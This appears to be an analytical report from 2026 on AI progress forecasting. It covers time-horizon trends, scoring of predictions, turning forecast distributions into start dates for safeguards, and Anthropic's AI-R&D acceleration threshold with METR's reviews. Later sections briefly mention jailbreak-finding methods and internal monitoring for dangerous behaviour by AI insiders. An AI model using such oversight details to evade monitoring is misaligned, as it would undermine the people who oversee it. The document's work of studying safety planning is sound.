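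Another way to look for a shared bias is to see how forecasters revise their predictions. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance this month and expects to give it 30% next month. They should say 30% now, since they already believe they will have reason to. More generally, a forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't expect to move in a particular direction:

expected probability tomorrow = probability today

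Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction suggest that forecasters react too slowly to new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have consistently shifted towards earlier dates. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

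A shift in one direction doesn't prove bias, because one big surprise, such as the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, can move everyone's forecasts at once. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways, later in December 2025 and earlier in the three updates of 2026. Surveys are also noisy. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can change the median answer by 10 to 15 years.

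Missing data make it hard to tell why a forecast failed. A prediction may have been too low because companies used more computing power than the forecaster expected, or because the same computing power produced better models. To separate these causes, an analyst needs both the training compute and the time horizon of many systems. Costa found both for only seven systems. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his audit, including all those from 2026.

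### Horizons and dates for automated research

A perfect record of predicting time horizons since 2019 would only weakly support a forecaster's date for automated research, because the date also depends on the horizon required. Suppose two forecasters agree that the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. One thinks an AI company will prefer AI to its software engineers at a horizon of one work year, which gives a date of May 2028. The other thinks it will take 125 work years, which gives June 2030. They predict the same METR measurements until the horizon reaches a work year, so no measurement before then can give a reason to prefer one date over the other.

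A forecast can be right about METR's tasks but wrong about research inside an AI company. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. On METR's tasks, they reached that level months early, given the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On real research at OpenAI, however, agents working alone still succeeded at only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October.

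Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is more relevant because it was about the speed of research itself. According to Zvi, he predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. If AI's contribution at Anthropic was a factor of 1.7, as METR's estimate implies, he predicted less than half of the gain.

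This score is less certain than those for time horizons. The lower end of METR's range implies a factor of only 1.2, so the upper part of Greenblatt's range could still be right. METR's estimate describes October, when the effect was probably larger than earlier in the year. Lifland and colleagues considered a speed-up of 1.2 plausible for May, so Greenblatt's forecast would be more accurate if read as an average over 2026 than as the October level. And if extra computing power caused most of the acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects, Greenblatt may have been about right.

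Very few predictions of fully automated research have reached their deadlines. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that it would happen by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could fire all its researchers and engineers and progress would slow by only 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again, though she still considered automation much more likely within three to five years than within one. OpenAI's November report describes people as a core part of its research, so full automation is unlikely in the remaining weeks of 2026.

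If a year passes without AI research being automated, that will be weak evidence about the judgement of a forecaster who put the chance of automation at 10%. She gave this outcome a 90% chance, and a sceptic who put automation at 1% gave it 99%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 99/90, or 1.1. Even five such years in a row, with the same two forecasts each time, would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.6.

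Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* replaces Anthropic's definition, which was too vague to test, with a more precise one and puts the chance at about 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen along the way.

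Intermediate predictions let outsiders find errors before the final date. *AI 2027* contained many, so its authors could grade it after only a year. But most of the scored predictions concern benchmarks, revenue or how much AI helps people, and none of these directly shows how well AI would do research without people. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that independent institutions compare influential forecasting models with outcomes as evidence accumulates, and that AI companies track the automation of their own research in a standard format.

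## Using projected dates as advance notice

Forecasts of AI progress have missed by a year or more, but a company that wants safeguards in place before AI automates its research still has to decide when to start building them. A single predicted date is of little help unless the company also knows how likely automation is to arrive before that date, how long the safeguards take to build, and how much worse it is to finish them late than early.

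### From a forecast to a starting date

A forecast can serve as advance notice if it gives probabilities for a range of dates when AI might cross a capability threshold. Planners first decide how much risk they will accept that AI crosses the threshold before a safeguard is ready. They then find the date by which the forecast probability of crossing reaches that limit, and start preparing the safeguard early enough to finish by then. A planner who aims to finish on the median date accepts an even chance of being late.

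Take GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon of September 2026 as the starting point. The doubling time could be three months (close to METR's fastest estimate from January), 3.6 months (its November estimate) or seven months (the long-run trend). The required horizon could be one work month, three work months or a work year. The crossing-date formula then gives these waiting times, in months from Astra's release:

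| Doubling time | 167 hours (20% likely) | 500 hours (40%) | 2,000 hours (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (25% likely) | 6.2 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| 3.6 months (50%) | 7.4 | 13.1 | 20.3 |
| 7 months (25%) | 14.4 | 25.5 | 39.5 |

The percentages are illustrative, and other forecasters would choose different ones. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of its row and column percentages. A doubling time of 3.6 months and a required horizon of 500 hours, for example, have a joint probability of 20%. Adding up all the combinations that come before a given date gives the chance that a safeguard finished on that date is too late. For a safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare, counting from the start of each month:

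| Preparation starts | Safeguard ready | Chance that AI crosses first |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | April 2027 | 5% |
| June 2026 | June 2027 | 15% |
| September 2026 | September 2027 | 25% |
| December 2026 | December 2027 | 50% |
| March 2027 | March 2028 | 60% |
| June 2027 | June 2028 | 80% |

A planner who tolerates a 25% chance of being late has to start by early October 2026, more than six weeks before METR published its update. One who tolerates only a 10% chance has to start by mid-April, before Astra existed. A planner could still have made nearly the same forecast in April. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months, which is within the range of METR's January estimates, would bring that to about 45 hours in September.

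The preparation time matters as much as the forecast. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027, more than ten months later, and the completion date as 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident that it would succeed at all. In the example, if a safeguard begun in December 2026 takes seven and a half months instead of 12, the chance of being late falls from 50% to 15%.

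### False alarms and late alarms

How strict the limit should be depends on the cost of each error. Let *a* be the cost of every month that a safeguard is ready before anyone needs it, and *b* the cost of every month that it is late. Postponing completion by a month saves *a* if AI hasn't crossed the threshold by then and costs *b* if it has. If the chance that it has crossed is *p*, postponing pays as long as (1 − *p*) × *a* is greater than *p* × *b*. The limit is therefore

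limit = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If each month early does as much harm as each month late, the limit is 50% and the median is the right target. If each month late does three times as much harm as each month early, the limit is 25%, and if it does nine times as much, the limit is 10%.

Responding to a false alarm can set a company back. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he called this a significant delay given the competition. Anthropic had also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. False alarms also make people take the next warning less seriously.

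For some safeguards, the formula understates the harm of being late. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) a week before better security is in place, the company can't undo the theft by finishing the security work. So it makes little sense to require the same minimum probability of an early crossing for every safeguard. Recording what AI agents do inside a company is fairly cheap and is useful even if the forecast is wrong, so a small probability is enough to justify it, while delaying a training run requires a higher one.

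### What shortens the lead time

Companies can use their best models for research before releasing them, so a trend in released models gives too late a date for a company's internal research. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Indian Express reports that this model finished training in July. Amodei has written that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Four months is more than one doubling at the recent rate. In the example, if a company's internal models are four months ahead of its released ones, the chance that a safeguard begun in September 2026 will be late rises from 25% to 50%.

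Testing and publication take more time. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff. At the recent rate, the longest time horizon of any model doubles in less than 16 weeks.

Saturated tests can remove the warning altogether, leaving a company with evidence that is easy to dismiss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* raised the same problem after Anthropic reported that all of its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The remaining evidence included a survey in which power users reported a median uplift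 of two. According to the thread, this figure was probably inflated, but there was very little evidence to rule out an imminent acceleration.

### Several indicators and fixed rules

Forecasters can protect themselves against the failure of one series by following several. Suppose each of three indicators raises a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real acceleration 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many indicators have to agree:

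| Rule | False alarms | Real accelerations detected |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% | 60% |
| At least two of three | 3% | 65% |
| Any of three | 27% | 94% |

Requiring two of three indicators before acting makes a planner less likely to act too early or too late than relying on a single indicator. A planner who fears being late far more than being early may still prefer to act on any one of the three. In practice the indicators' errors aren't independent, so the benefit is smaller. It is largest when the indicators measure different things, such as test scores, the share of research done by AI and the training compute of new models.

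Revenue could mislead on its own because, unlike time horizons, the combined figure can grow faster even if no single company does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases.

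A forecaster should also write down beforehand how new data will change the forecast. For example, the rule could be to switch to the previous year's growth rate if two record-setting models in a row are more than half a doubling above the trend. Without a rule, the forecaster can always dismiss the first surprising model as an outlier and the second as a lucky choice of tasks. The threshold for automated AI research should also stay fixed, or the forecaster should at least keep the old version alongside the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

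### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI progress that fits two years' worth into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, explains the conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects such a doubling but has not yet observed it, or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

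In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR asked for more leading indicators, which change before the results of faster research appear in finished models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, so outsiders couldn't check much of the argument.

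In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the speed-up of 2025, though it considered AI a key reason the faster trends had continued. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

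The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the true factor is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, an estimate of 1.97 means the chance of a factor above two is just under one half. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of roughly that size, an estimate of 1.63 implies a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 implies about 15%. According to Zvi, Anthropic's September system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. With only that lower bound, the true speed-up could be well below the threshold or well above it. A rule with a 10% limit would have required Anthropic to act without first determining which was true.

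Anthropic's public position then changed within 15 days. On 26 October, in the first filing for its stock-market listing, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, and Ajeya Cotra concluded from it and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and wrote in the system card that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in the amended filing that set the price range for its shares, it announced that it had met the threshold.

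Cotra and Anthropic now agree on the result, but for different reasons. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that the doubling has happened. Anthropic bases its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This also explains how it could clear Mythos 5.2 one day and declare the threshold met the next. Outsiders can't evaluate the forecast, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report and didn't specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when. Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

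### Whether the notice was usable

Anthropic's own public warning ("may imminently meet") came on 2 November, only eight days before it announced "met" on 10 November, which is too little time to put any serious safeguard in place. The data behind the August report would have given almost three months' notice of the announcement if Anthropic had published the figures that imply 1.97. Someone using public data could have seen in January that time horizons were doubling much faster than in the long-run trend, but the faster doubling was industry-wide and didn't show whether AI was the cause. In August, the AI Futures Project's model still made the research speed-up implied by METR's November estimate look very unlikely.

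Whether the jailbreak-finding method was ready in time depends on when the threshold was crossed. The method is one of the measures that Anthropic's policy calls for at the threshold. Anthropic finished it five weeks before declaring the threshold met, but 12 weeks after 15 July, by which time METR thinks the crossing may already have happened. The method was ready in 2026 only because Anthropic had set the goal in February, when nobody had established that progress was accelerating. A rough trend was reason enough to start early, because the method would be useful anyway and waiting for proof of the acceleration would have left almost no time.

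Other preparations were still under way when Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. The policy also calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for dangerous behaviour by human and AI insiders. In its filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced the training delay and said it was not a response to a security incident. According to Business Today, the company was moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

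Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that nobody outside the company can check either the original training date or the new one. The first point suggests that Anthropic did begin to act before it declared the threshold met. The second is harder to answer, because outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the delay.

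Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. That may well be prudent, but it makes released models an even poorer guide to what the company can do internally.

### Proposals for regular reporting

Outsiders need frequent indicators from inside the companies. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows more than threefold between six-monthly reports and about 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) contains a plan for regular assessments of each AI company, which METR would combine into public assessments of the whole industry. The assessments would use information requested from the companies, capability tests and extrapolation. Combining them would help to show whether an acceleration like Anthropic's is happening at other companies.

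Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. In September, it proposed metrics for the speed of AI development, including the share of research that Claude leads (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis of its pace, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Such reports would be more useful if companies dated models by the end of training, ran the same tests on each new model, and published forecasts that others could later score. Even forecasts released after a delay would let outsiders check whether a company's expectations deserve trust.

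In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, meaning outside reviewers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports these requirements but doubts they will be very effective. He thinks any company that wanted to could game a risk report, and that evaluators aren't getting the full access companies promised because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Auditing powers also have no effect unless someone uses them, and by August, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, had not asked for one.

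Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. This would create lead time without a forecast, because the wait would start when the model was finished. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 14 days leaves little or no time to act on the result. An investigation as long as METR's 11-week one at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60.
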